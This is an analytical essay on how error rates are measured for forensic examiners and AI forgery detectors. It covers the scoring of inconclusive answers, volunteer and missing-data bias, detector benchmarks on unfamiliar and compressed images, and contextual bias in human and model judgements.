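In the 2025 fingerprint study, leaving out inconclusive and "no value" answers changes the false positive rate only slightly. False identifications are 0.2% of all nonmated responses. Without those answers, 70.0% of the responses remain, so the rate becomes 0.2 / 70.0, or about 0.3%. For bullets in the FBI/Ames study, the same exclusion nearly triples the rate, from 20 in 2,842 (0.7%) to 20 in 981 (2.0%).

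PCAST wanted the error rate calculated from conclusive answers only, because the answer a prosecutor uses against a defendant is usually a conclusive one. It gave an extreme example in which 1,000 tests produce 990 inconclusives, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Dividing the 10 errors by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusive answer was wrong.

Monson and colleagues include inconclusives in the total but do not count them as errors. They argue that some bullets carry too few usable marks, for example because of corrosion or damage, and that an examiner should then say so instead of guessing. They also cite Alex Biedermann and co-workers, who argue that an inconclusive cannot be false because it is not a claim about the source.

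*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) cites trial testimony that the company Collaborative Testing Services counted inconclusives as errors in its tests until about 1998. High error rates in firearms work seem to have contributed to the change.

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating error rates twice, first counting every inconclusive result as an identification and then counting every one as an exclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration describes this procedure for medical tests. For the FBI/Ames cartridge cases, it gives a false positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4% and a false negative rate between 1.76% and 25.6%.

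| False positive rate | Fingerprints, 2025 | Bullets, FBI/Ames | Cartridge cases, FBI/Ames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusives in the total, not counted as errors | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Inconclusives left out | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Inconclusives counted as identifications | 16% | 66% | 51% |

(The fingerprint column leaves out prints of no value.)

The bottom row shows how much the result could change if examiners had to decide every time. It does not mean that firearms examiners falsely match half of all cartridge cases from different guns, because no examiner reported those inconclusives as matches. When an examiner has linked a defendant to a gun, PCAST's rate is closer to what the court needs. But that rate can mislead when examiners avoid the hard items, so the inconclusives should always appear next to it.

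Another proposal is to count an inconclusive as a mistake if nearly all other experts reached a conclusion on the same pair. But the majority may be wrong. In a palm print study that Monson and colleagues discuss, the consensus was wrong in 36 of the 45 cases in which one examiner declared an identification against a consensus for exclusion.

An inconclusive decision can also be evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 firearms examiners and found low error rates, with more than a fifth of all decisions inconclusive. Inconclusives were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns, so they pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Similarly, examiners in the FBI/Ames study called 65% of the different-gun bullet sets inconclusive but only 20% of the same-gun sets, which makes an inconclusive about three times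 as likely if the guns differ. A jury would therefore be wrong to take "inconclusive" to mean "it might well be his gun", at least for material like this.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Khan and Carriquiry, both statisticians, counted inconclusive answers as correct for the sake of argument, to present the published error rates as favorably as possible. They still found two serious problems.

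The examiners in these studies are mostly volunteers, who may be better at the task than examiners who don't volunteer. A minority in the 2011 fingerprint study took part because their employers encouraged or required it. The plan for the FBI/Ames study also limited participation to members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Courts don't require this of expert witnesses. When Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had been witnesses in court cases, only 38% were both current members of the association and public employees.

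The sample was less restricted than planned. Monson and colleagues report that examiners did not have to belong to the association, and 18 participants said their laboratories were not accredited. They also argue that nobody has shown volunteers to be more accurate, and that any extra care in a test should be offset by the lack of a second check. That may be true, but it is an assumption the study could not test, because it had no results from examiners who did not take part.

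The other problem is missing answers. In the FBI/Ames study, 173 of the 256 examiners who expressed interest took part, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that they left about 35% of their assigned comparisons unanswered over all rounds. In the palm-print study, 185 of the 328 people who enrolled gave at least one usable decision on a nonmated pair, and they completed only 63% of the nonmated comparisons assigned to them.

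Answers missing at random have little effect on an error rate, but the rate will be too low if examiners tend to skip the items they would have got wrong. Suppose examiners answer 65 of every 100 items and get 1% of those wrong, but would have got 5% of the other 35 wrong. The published error rate would be 1%, while the rate across all 100 items would be 0.65 + 1.75 = 2.4%.

The palm-print study provides some evidence of this. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* gives its false positive rate as 0.7%. Participants employed outside the United States made half of the false identifications, although they were only 18% of the active participants. They also made up 29% of those who left more than half of their items blank, compared with 19% of the examiners in the analysis. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Khan and Carriquiry found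 a similar pattern for examiners in unaccredited laboratories, but not for two other characteristics that the original researchers had linked to errors. The evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers who ran the study declined to release the information about unanswered items that could settle the question.

Monson and colleagues checked whether firearms examiners who dropped out of the study had been less accurate than those who stayed, and found no significant difference. But the comparison included very few errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

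### Are the firearms studies invalid?

Cuellar and colleagues went further. They reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and found the same five flaws in nearly all of them:

- No study worked out beforehand how many guns, examiners and items it needed.
- The examiners, guns and ammunition did not represent the full range of casework.
- The error rates counted inconclusives as correct or ignored them.
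- The confidence intervals were missing or wrong.
- The analysis did not deal properly with missing answers.

They consider any one of the last four serious enough to make a study scientifically unsound. They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown, not that the rates are high.

Monson and colleagues' confidence intervals allowed for differences between examiners but not between guns, although they acknowledge that the model of gun seemed to affect the error rate. Results also varied widely between pistols of the same model. Examiners correctly excluded a match in 26% to 86% of comparisons between different guns, depending on which of 27 Berettas had fired the cartridge cases. The cartridge cases came from only 37 guns, so the thousands of comparisons are not independent tests.

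Monson and colleagues gave 1.57% as the upper limit of the false positive rate for cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues calculated that a valid interval would extend to at least 18%, using only the number of guns, the estimated error rate and the design of the study. The published limit is therefore clearly too low, though this does not make 18% a likely rate. An analysis that also used the actual pattern of errors from gun to gun might well give a narrower range.

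In January 2026, Chin, Growns and colleagues replied in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, disputing that a study with one of these flaws is useful only for planning better studies. They argue that such a study can still contribute to a wider body of research, because other studies can make up for its weaknesses. They agree, however, that the research as a whole has to avoid the flaws and that, judging by the evidence from Cuellar and colleagues, it has not.

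Chin and colleagues are right that one serious weakness doesn't make a study worthless. Hardly any experiment is free of serious weaknesses, and the FBI/Ames results at least rule out the idea that examiners match hard specimens more or less at random. But studies can make up for each other's weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ, so thirty studies of volunteers are no more informative about examiners who never volunteer than one such study is.

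*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to evaluate comparisons of damaged bullets. Its 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons in total.

### When examiners know it is a test

Examiners may behave differently when they know someone will check their answers, and "inconclusive" is a safe answer when it never counts as an error. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), firearms examiners said that about 20% of their casework conclusions were inconclusive. In some error-rate studies, more than 50% were.

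That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mix of items could explain much of it. Examiners reach more inconclusive results when the guns differ, and two thirds of the FBI/Ames sets came from different guns. For same-gun sets the inconclusive rate was 20% to 24%, close to what examiners report for casework. The hard specimens complicate this comparison, however.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has more direct evidence. It began slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work in December 2015, according to *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022). Examiners knew about the mock cases but not which ones they were. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that an examiner who spotted a mock case won a gift card, and one who mistook a real case for a mock one owed the director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test by the smell of the gun.

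In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, published an analysis of these data with the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, and others. They reported that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a case as a test. Scurich called this direct proof that people change their behaviour in such studies. Itiel Dror wrote in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* that the data refute the validity of black-box studies as conducted so far.

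Others disagree. Max Guyll told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data. The forensic scientist Todd Weller said that one laboratory's quality checks were not comparable with national studies, and that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. The journal's editor said that it had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper. Stout himself said that the programme existed for quality control and involved few people. Only three of 11 examiners had recognised that they were being tested.

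The mock cases that examiners recognised as tests were also not chosen at random. A mock case that looks or smells odd may be harder to judge, which would produce more inconclusives even if the examiners' attitude had not changed. Dror's conclusion therefore seems much too strong for this evidence. A better experiment would tell a random half of the examiners that a case is a test and leave the other half unaware.

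### Faults to avoid

Most of these problems could spoil a test of any examiner, human or machine. Besides meeting PCAST's six conditions, someone designing a new test should avoid:

- letting examiners, or the people who sell their services, decide who takes part
- dropping unanswered items without finding out who left them and how hard they were
- publishing an error rate without the full split of answers for each kind of item
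- scoring inconclusives so that an examiner can improve its error rate by declining hard items
- taking thousands of items from a few sources and treating them as independent
- reporting only an average when a few examiners, or one kind of material, produce most of the errors
- letting examiners recognise which items are tests
- choosing the number of items without working out how precise the result will be

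## How accurate are AI detectors on realistic material?

The studies of human examiners counted errors on same-source and different-source items separately. Tests of AI detectors often report only accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, which can be the same for two detectors that make opposite mistakes.

*Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for several general-purpose multimodal models. The researchers showed each model 1,000 genuine photographs from a public collection and 1,000 fakes. Image generators made half of the fakes from written descriptions, and editing models made the other half by altering real photographs. The researchers inspected the fully generated images for realism before choosing 500, so these fakes are probably harder to detect than a random sample.

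| Model | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Fakes caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, 2025) | 3.4% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 4.2% | 22.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen-3-VL-30B (Alibaba, 2025) | 5.4% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen-3-VL-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 6.5% | 55.4% | 74.5% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.5% overall, passing 96.6% of the genuine images but missing almost two thirds of the fakes. A model that caught 96.6% of fakes but passed only 34.5% of genuine images would have the same overall accuracy, and an insurer that used it would accuse about two in three honest customers.

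Overall accuracy also depends on what share of the images are fake. If only 1% were fake, a program that always answered "genuine" would be 99% accurate.

A flag from Gemini is a good reason to look more closely, because Gemini flagged fakes at about ten times the rate it flagged genuine images (a likelihood ratio of about 10). Its "genuine" verdict is weak evidence, because 655 of the 1,621 images that it passed (40%) were fakes. Qwen-3-VL-235B has a much better overall figure, but its flags are no stronger as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 8.5.

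### Newer detectors against newer generators

All four of those models are old by late-2026 standards. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested some later ones on 350 portraits from seven image generators and 50 genuine portraits. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from 58.3% accuracy for GPT-4o to 64.5% for GPT-5 and 78.8% for GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3 reached 69.5%. Models released since may well do better.

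The generators have improved as well. The six detectors in the study averaged 80.6% on images from Flux.2 Pro, but only 50.4% on images from Gemini 3, about the same as guessing.

These scores combine errors on genuine and fake portraits, and the study is too small to measure false positive rates precisely. By the formula for error-free tests, a detector that made no errors on 50 genuine photographs could still have a false positive rate of 5.8%, which is above PCAST's limit. The study is better evidence of which generators are hard to detect than of how often a detector would flag a genuine photograph as fake.

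In a second experiment, each model was given a genuine portrait and a fake and asked to identify the fake. GPT-5.2 was correct 82.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 was correct 45.5% of the time overall but only 21.3% when the fake came from Gemini 3, which means it picked the genuine photograph as the fake in nearly four out of five of those cases.

Gemini 2.5 scored too far below 50% to have been guessing, so it must have been using some cue that usually pointed to the wrong picture. It may have learned from older fakes that odd lighting or untidy backgrounds suggest an AI-generated image, in which case a very clean new fake would look more genuine than an ordinary photograph. The experiment does not test that explanation, but it shows that a detector's cues can make it less accurate than chance when generators change.

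### From familiar fakes to unfamiliar ones

Unlike general-purpose models such as Gemini, specialist detectors are trained for these tests, and they usually perform best on fakes like those they trained on. Li, Xu and Chen (2026), in *VIGIL*, built the OmniFake benchmark to measure how fast performance falls as the fakes become less familiar. The specialist detectors train on 40,000 face images, with fakes from only three older generators, and are then tested at five levels.

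The table gives accuracy at each level, averaged over that level's collections. VIGIL is the researchers' own detector, which gives written reasons for its verdicts. DDA is a 2025 detector that returns only a label, and the researchers retrained it on the same images as VIGIL. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from 2026, had no such training.

| Level | Fakes in the test | VIGIL | DDA | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
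| 1 | The same three generators, new faces | 98.6% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | New generators of related types | 96.7% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| 3 | New types of generator, including commercial and video models | 95.5% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| 4 | Real photographs with local edits or restored faces | 89.5% | 81.0% | 59.0% |
| 5 | Images from social media and other uncontrolled sources | 86.0% | 80.7% | 70.1% |

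VIGIL handles new generators well but makes about ten times as many errors at level 5 as at level 1. Its scores also vary widely around its average, and it scored only 72.2% on the hardest of the four level-5 collections. Over all the collections, GPT-5.5 averaged 72.1% and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.0%. Both did worst at level 4, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.0%.

Li and colleagues use accuracy as their main measure and report false positives and missed fakes separately in a supplement. Accuracy still limits how high those two error rates can be. When a test contains equal numbers of genuine and fake images, as OmniFake does overall, the false positive rate and the share of missed fakes add up to twice the overall error rate. If level 1 is evenly split too, VIGIL's two rates add up to 2.8% there, so it cannot have flagged more than 2.8% of the genuine images. At level 5 they add up to 28%,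 so VIGIL might have flagged 1% of the genuine images and missed 27% of the fakes, or flagged 27% and missed 1%. An insurer might accept the first combination for sorting claims but could hardly use the second.

Level 4 also counts restored images as manipulated. Three of its four collections consist of faces that a restoration program has sharpened or repaired. A customer who sharpens a blurred photograph of a real dent has manipulated it in the same sense, but hasn't necessarily lied about anything. A detector could match the benchmark's labels perfectly and still mislead an insurer about that customer.

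The same decline occurs outside still images. In *Omni-Fake*, a separate project despite the similar name, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images, sound, video and "talking heads" (clips of a person speaking). Performance fell for every kind of material in the second round of tests, which used only forgery methods absent from training. On talking heads, the specialist detector RealForensics dropped from 86.7 to 71.6 on F1, a score out of 100 that both false positives and missed fakes reduce. The researchers' own model, Omni-Fake-R1, dropped from 95.5 to 86.2.

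People showed a slightly different pattern from the detectors. In the researchers' quality checks, human viewers correctly classified 94% of the familiar talking heads and 89% of the unfamiliar ones, but their accuracy on ordinary videos rose from 83% on the familiar set to 91% on the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar ordinary videos may have contained more obvious fakes, but the result illustrates that detectors struggle with unfamiliar material because of what they trained on, and not always because the fakes are better.

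### What sharing does to a file

A photograph that reaches an insurer or a court has often passed through a messaging app or a social network. These services usually shrink and compress images, and may remove the metadata, which is information about when and how the image was made.

Researchers can imitate part of this by compressing or blurring their test images. Li and colleagues found that VIGIL's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3% under fairly strong JPEG compression and to 87.4% under heavy blur. DDA's fell from 88.8% to 85.2% with the same compression and to 77.8% with the same blur. C2P-CLIP, another 2025 detector, dropped from 72.2% to 52.8% after the lightest compression tested, which most viewers would hardly notice.

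The Omni-Fake project reports a similarly mild loss for its own model, from 92.5% to 89.9% under JPEG compression. Li and colleagues describe this as a test on unfamiliar material, but the starting figure of 92.52% is exactly the average of the model's four scores on familiar material, and the model scored lower on new fakes. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model detects compressed fakes from a new generator, which are what an insurer should expect.

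Tests like these also apply one change at a time. A picture that someone crops, sends through two apps and then saves as a screenshot has gone through several changes in an unknown order. Level 5 of OmniFake comes closer to this because its images had circulated online. The best detector there misclassified one image in seven.

### Learned shortcuts

C2P-CLIP's collapse suggests that it relied on very fine traces in the pixels, which compression destroys. A detector can learn to use such traces as a shortcut when the genuine and fake training images were collected in different ways. For example, if only the genuine images were compressed, the detector can tell them from the fakes by recognising compression.

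Salamon and colleagues call this the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people asking the questions. The shortcut works as long as the test images come from the same sources as the training images, so a high score on familiar material cannot rule it out. It fails when the sources change. Sending a fake through a messaging app gives it the compression that the detector associates with genuine photographs, while a genuine image that arrives uncompressed may look fake.

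Visible logos and watermarks are other possible shortcuts. Google's image generators add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the pixels, and the researchers tested whether Gemini used it to recognise Google's images. They downloaded images from Gemini's website, cropped out the visible logo, and disrupted the watermark in one set by having another image model lightly repaint each picture.

These results show no sign that Gemini used the SynthID watermark as a shortcut. Its accuracy was about 10% lower on images with the watermark intact than on the repainted images, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on the watermark. Salamon and colleagues suggest that adding the watermark may smooth over flaws that Gemini would otherwise notice. It is at least as likely that repainting introduced new flaws, because it passed each image through a second generator. A fairer comparison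 would also repaint some images that never had a watermark.

### Does a detector recognise its own family?

Google's model could plausibly be either good or bad at recognising images from Google's generators. It could be good because the two may share training material, and the detector's training data may include many such images. It could be bad if both models have learned the same patterns for what a normal photograph looks like, because the generator's images would then fit the detector's patterns.

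The Kent results for single images allow a rough check of whether detectors do better on images from their own company's generators, because each of the six detectors was tested on two such generators. Averaging the published scores gives about 60% accuracy on images from the detector's own company and 67% on other images. Much of that gap comes from Flux.2 Pro, which was easy to detect and belonged to none of the detectors' companies. Excluding it lowers the 67% to 64%. Salamon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.384, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 38% of the time if there were no real difference).

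Accuracy varies a lot between individual pairs of detector and generator. GPT-5 scored about 51% on images from both of OpenAI's generators, but 88.6% on images from Flux.2 Pro and 91.9% on those from Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 scored 79.9% on images from Gemini 2.5 and 40.3% on images from Gemini 3. The generator's quality seems to matter more than who made it.

The test by Kuckreja and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Google's models made roughly two fifths of the fakes, but Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 34.5% of all the fakes. Even if every fake it detected came from Google's models, it must have missed some of theirs.

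### Research figures, receipts and text

Most of the evidence so far concerns faces and ordinary photographs. THEMIS provides a harder test, on research fraud, with results for sixteen models from 2025 or earlier. Its best-known figure is GPT-5's 56.15%. This is an average score, lowered when a model does much better on some tasks than on others, so it does not mean that GPT-5 was right 56% of the time.

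GPT-5's accuracy varied with the type of forgery. On forgeries that the researchers made, it correctly answered 72.7% of questions about objects copied within one picture, 43.5% about pictures spliced together from two sources, and 44.3% about AI-generated material. It also did poorly at identifying how a duplicated figure had been altered. Its F1 score fell from 38% to 17% as the number of alterations rose from one to three, for example when the copy had been rotated, resized and recoloured.

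Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on splicing and copying in retracted papers, at 50.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44.6% and GPT-5 at 43.6%. Ma and colleagues conclude that their artificial forgeries are about as deceptive as real ones, except that real splicing is harder to detect. This seems fair for the stronger models. But Qwen-VL-Max scored only 6.7% on the real cases, compared with 30.4% on artificial splicing and 87.4% on artificial copying, so an editor who had seen only the artificial results would have badly overestimated it.

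The real cases are known frauds, so scores on them measure how often a model misses or misidentifies fraud, but not how often it would wrongly flag an honest scientist's work. The artificial part includes untouched figures, but its main scores don't include a separate false-positive measure.

The closest comparison for receipts is probably level 4 of OmniFake. A driver who changes the total on a genuine receipt makes a small edit to an otherwise real image, the kind of fake that the general-purpose models misjudged most often. Receipts differ from faces, though, partly because their text gives a detector extra clues, such as sums that don't add up. THEMIS includes a similar task, with captions whose numbers or trends no longer match the figure. The best model on that task, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, judged 66.3% of the items correctly. A good score on fully generated portraits is therefore a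 poor reason to trust a system with altered receipts.

NOTAI.AI, a detector of AI-written text, was tested on texts from the same collection as its training data, which corresponds to level 1 of OmniFake, the easiest level. On other kinds of essays or reports, its false positive rate could be considerably higher than 5.3% and its sensitivity lower.

An average rate can also hide differences between groups of writers. NOTAI.AI relies partly on how predictable a text is, and people writing in a second language may use more common words and simpler sentences, which could make their work look machine-made. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the texts by nine tenths of the writers and 26% of the texts by the remaining tenth. Its overall false positive rate would still be 5.3%. A university that relied on that average would not know that one group faced almost nine times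 the risk of a false accusation.

Detectors of fake faces can have the same problem. Salamon and colleagues warn that collections dominated by some groups lead to more false positives for the others. They took their genuine portraits from a widely used collection in which nearly 70% of the faces are white and only 4.2% are Black. They chose their 50 photographs by hand to balance age, gender and ethnicity. This makes the overall score fairer but leaves too few people in each group to measure separate error rates.

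### Two tools for the courts

The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) describes an attempt to build a free, open-source detector for courts. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, co-directs the two-year project. Her team combined several leading algorithms by voting to determine whether an item is AI-generated.

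The committee has seemed to work better in the laboratory than outside it. Grossman tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. She points out that an image from social media may have lost its metadata and changed through repeated sharing, and that the original may no longer exist when a case reaches court years later. The team is now less confident that one tool will solve the problem.

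Two trials are too few to establish a failure rate, but the disagreement is not surprising, since the detectors in AgentFoX often disagreed too. Detectors that rely on different traces will lose them at different points as a file is shared, so they may disagree most about the items that people dispute in court. Open disagreement is safer than a confident mistake because the user can see that the result is uncertain. Detectors that agree can still be wrong if they have learned the same shortcut.

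Magnet Forensics (2026), which develops software for digital investigators, makes a much more optimistic claim. In October it announced a peer-reviewed study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* that compares the AI expert system in its product Magnet Verify with human examiners. The researchers assembled 14 video files with known histories, including unedited camera files, edited files, social media clips, AI-generated videos and files chosen because they were hard to classify. Twenty trained examiners judged whether each file was authentic, and the researchers compared their opinions with the system's conclusions.

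According to Magnet Forensics' summary of its paper *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, the system performs "22% better than a human". It is unclear from the summary whether this means 22 percentage points or 22% more correct answers. If the examiners were right 70% of the time, the system would be right 92% of the time under the first reading and about 85% under the second. The summary also includes no separate rates for genuine and fake files.

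Fourteen files are very few for measuring either rate. The 20 examiners could produce 280 opinions, but the system counts as one examiner and gave 14. Even if it got all 14 right, its true error rate could be as high as 19% by the formula for error-free tests. The false positive rate is even less certain because it depends only on the genuine files. If seven of the files were genuine and the system judged them all correctly, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 35%.

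The comparison also tested AI and human examiners only on interpreting technical data from Verify, an authentication tool. Verify compares a file's encoding with a reference library to work out which camera or program produced it. This may well be a sounder basis for a verdict than a general-purpose model's visual impressions, because another examiner can check the match. But success at this task is not evidence that AI in general judges pictures better than people do.

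Magnet Forensics developed the system, conducted the study and sells the product. Its *Discover the truth behind digital evidence* offers customers the ability to "conclusively authenticate" evidence, and its *Authenticity on trial* recommends Verify to prosecutors who want recordings admitted in court. The company deserves credit for testing its system against known answers and submitting the work to peer review. But reviewers judge a paper on what it reports and don't usually rerun the experiment. By PCAST's standard, people with no stake in Verify would have to repeat the comparison with far more than 14 files.

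## Can case information bias an AI examiner?

Tests of detectors usually supply only an item and a plain question about it. In daily use, a system that accepts text may also receive the claim form, the customer's history and the handler's suspicions. Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to the examination influences a judgement. Most of what we know about it in forensic work comes from studies of people.

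### The Madrid error

The FBI's wrong identification of Brandon Mayfield is the best-documented case, because the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed it feature by feature. An FBI examiner marked seven features in a crime-scene print from a plastic bag and searched a database of prints from more than 47 million people, which returned Mayfield's print among the candidates. The crime-scene print actually came from another man, Daoud, whose fingerprint happened to have up to ten features similar to Mayfield's.

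After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed the type or position of five of his seven original features, and each change improved the match. Four of those five had been right the first time. He also charted five more features that do not exist on Daoud's finger, which raised the points of agreement from 10 to 15. The inquiry called this circular reasoning because the examiner was reading details from the known print back into the blurred one.

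Mayfield was a Muslim, and his lawsuit alleged that this had influenced the laboratory. The inquiry found that the laboratory did not know his religion when it identified him. But by the time the Spanish police disputed the match, the examiners knew his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The inquiry concluded that these facts probably contributed to their failure to reconsider.

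A second FBI examiner confirmed the match, knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The inquiry did not find enough evidence that this knowledge caused the error, partly because an independent court-appointed expert had also agreed with the match. That is a weak reason, since this expert also knew the FBI's conclusion.

The examiner needed Mayfield's print for the comparison but let it change his reading of the evidence, which is a problem with the order in which he examined them. The examiners also had information about Mayfield's religion and clients, which they didn't need to compare fingerprints and should never have had.

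### Experiments on examiners

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts who had agreed to be tested covertly within a year. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in casework in 2000. A colleague told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and told them to ignore that background and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one again called it a match.

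The obvious objection is that the sample was small. Four out of five experts changing their minds is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Dror and colleagues replied that even if they had tested 50 experts and nobody else had changed their mind, 4 in 50 would still have been swayed. That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

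The experiment also had no control group that saw the old pairs again without the story. A rough substitute is the FBI's retest, in which fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications after seven months. If each expert had a 10% chance of changing the answer anyway, at least four of the five would do so in about one in 2,200 such experiments, so chance is a poor explanation unless these pairs were unusually hard. But the story pushed the experts away from a match, so the paper does not show context producing a false identification, despite its title.

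In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from a DNA mixture in a Georgia gang rape case. One attacker had named other men in return for a lesser sentence, and state law required corroboration before a court could hear his testimony. The original analysts had concluded that one of the named men could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the case information, to 17 analysts at another accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four answered "inconclusive" and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

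Later papers often cite this study as demonstrating bias, but its evidence for that is thin. No second group of analysts received the story, so the study only compares 17 opinions with a single laboratory's conclusion. One of the 17 reached that conclusion without the story. Dror and Hampikian caution that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. Their firmer finding is that 17 colleagues who followed the same guidelines disagreed about the same data.

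Later research has mostly found similar but smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a follow-up in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That is not far above the 10% who change without any prompting. In the paper's own experiment, people misidentified a face more often when a randomly assigned label linked it to similar past crimes. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* reports a later experiment, which found that context also influenced examiners of digital evidence.

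The main contrary result comes from Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024). In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, they gave fingerprint experts and students varying amounts of case information before the participants compared fingerprints and shoeprints. Blinding them or removing the irrelevant details made no measurable difference. Context probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the hint is strong, as it was in 2006. How often context changes an ordinary verdict remains uncertain.

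### Remedies for people

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a former advisory body to the US government, held that laboratories should rely only on task-relevant information. The simplest way to achieve this is blinding, which means withholding all other information from the examiner. Many examiners currently receive information that is irrelevant to their task. According to *Biased and Biasing*, a review by Dror, more than 40% of formal requests for a fingerprint examination include the suspect's criminal record.

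Someone still has to know the case to decide which items need testing. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes how a case manager can do this. The manager has broad access to the file and passes on only what the examiner needs.

A comparison needs both prints, so the suspect's print cannot be withheld to prevent bias. Linear sequential unmasking instead controls when the examiner sees it. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure limits later changes to the record and requires the examiner to document them. In the Mayfield case, it would have given a reviewer five documented changes to question.

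Some direct evidence supports examining the trace first. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print usable when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that covers all kinds of evidence. Experts start with the evidence itself, then receive the other relevant information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Two further remedies are blind verification, in which a second examiner does not know the first's answer, and the evidence line-up, in which the examiner has to pick the suspect's sample from among several.

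*Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias is a problem in forensic science, but few thought it affected them, and many believed that willpower alone could prevent it.

### What carries over to a model?

Some detectors cannot take in case information. The classifier in NOTAI.AI, for instance, receives only 22 numbers calculated from the text, so a rumour about the writer cannot affect its result. A language or multimodal model, however, computes its answer from everything in its input, so a sentence about the claimant can affect the result just as the photograph can. Some causes of bias in human examiners, such as concern for their careers or fear of letting a terrorist go free, do not apply to such a model, but the effect may still be similar.

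Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which a forgery detector receives the same genuine and forged items with and without a case history. The closest evidence comes from studies using medical scans, pictures of unusual scenes and invented crimes.

Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four small open models 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription that supported the wrong answer. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, and about two thirds of the reversals came at the first objection.

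The prescription affected the models differently. When the user simply insisted, it raised the reversal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. When the user cited medical specialists, it lowered the rate of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps by making the model re-examine the scan. None of the four models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the rates can't be used to predict those of the much larger systems an insurer might buy. But the results suggest that a buyer cannot predict whether a prescription will raise or lower a particular model's reversal rate without testing that model.

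*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing sequential unmasking in software. The study used 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each with a sentence that falsely described the scene as normal. In the two-step versions, the model first described the picture in writing, and a second call then answered the question from that description and the sentence. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

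| Model | Picture alone | Picture and false sentence together | Two steps, sentence shown in both | Two steps, sentence held back until the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
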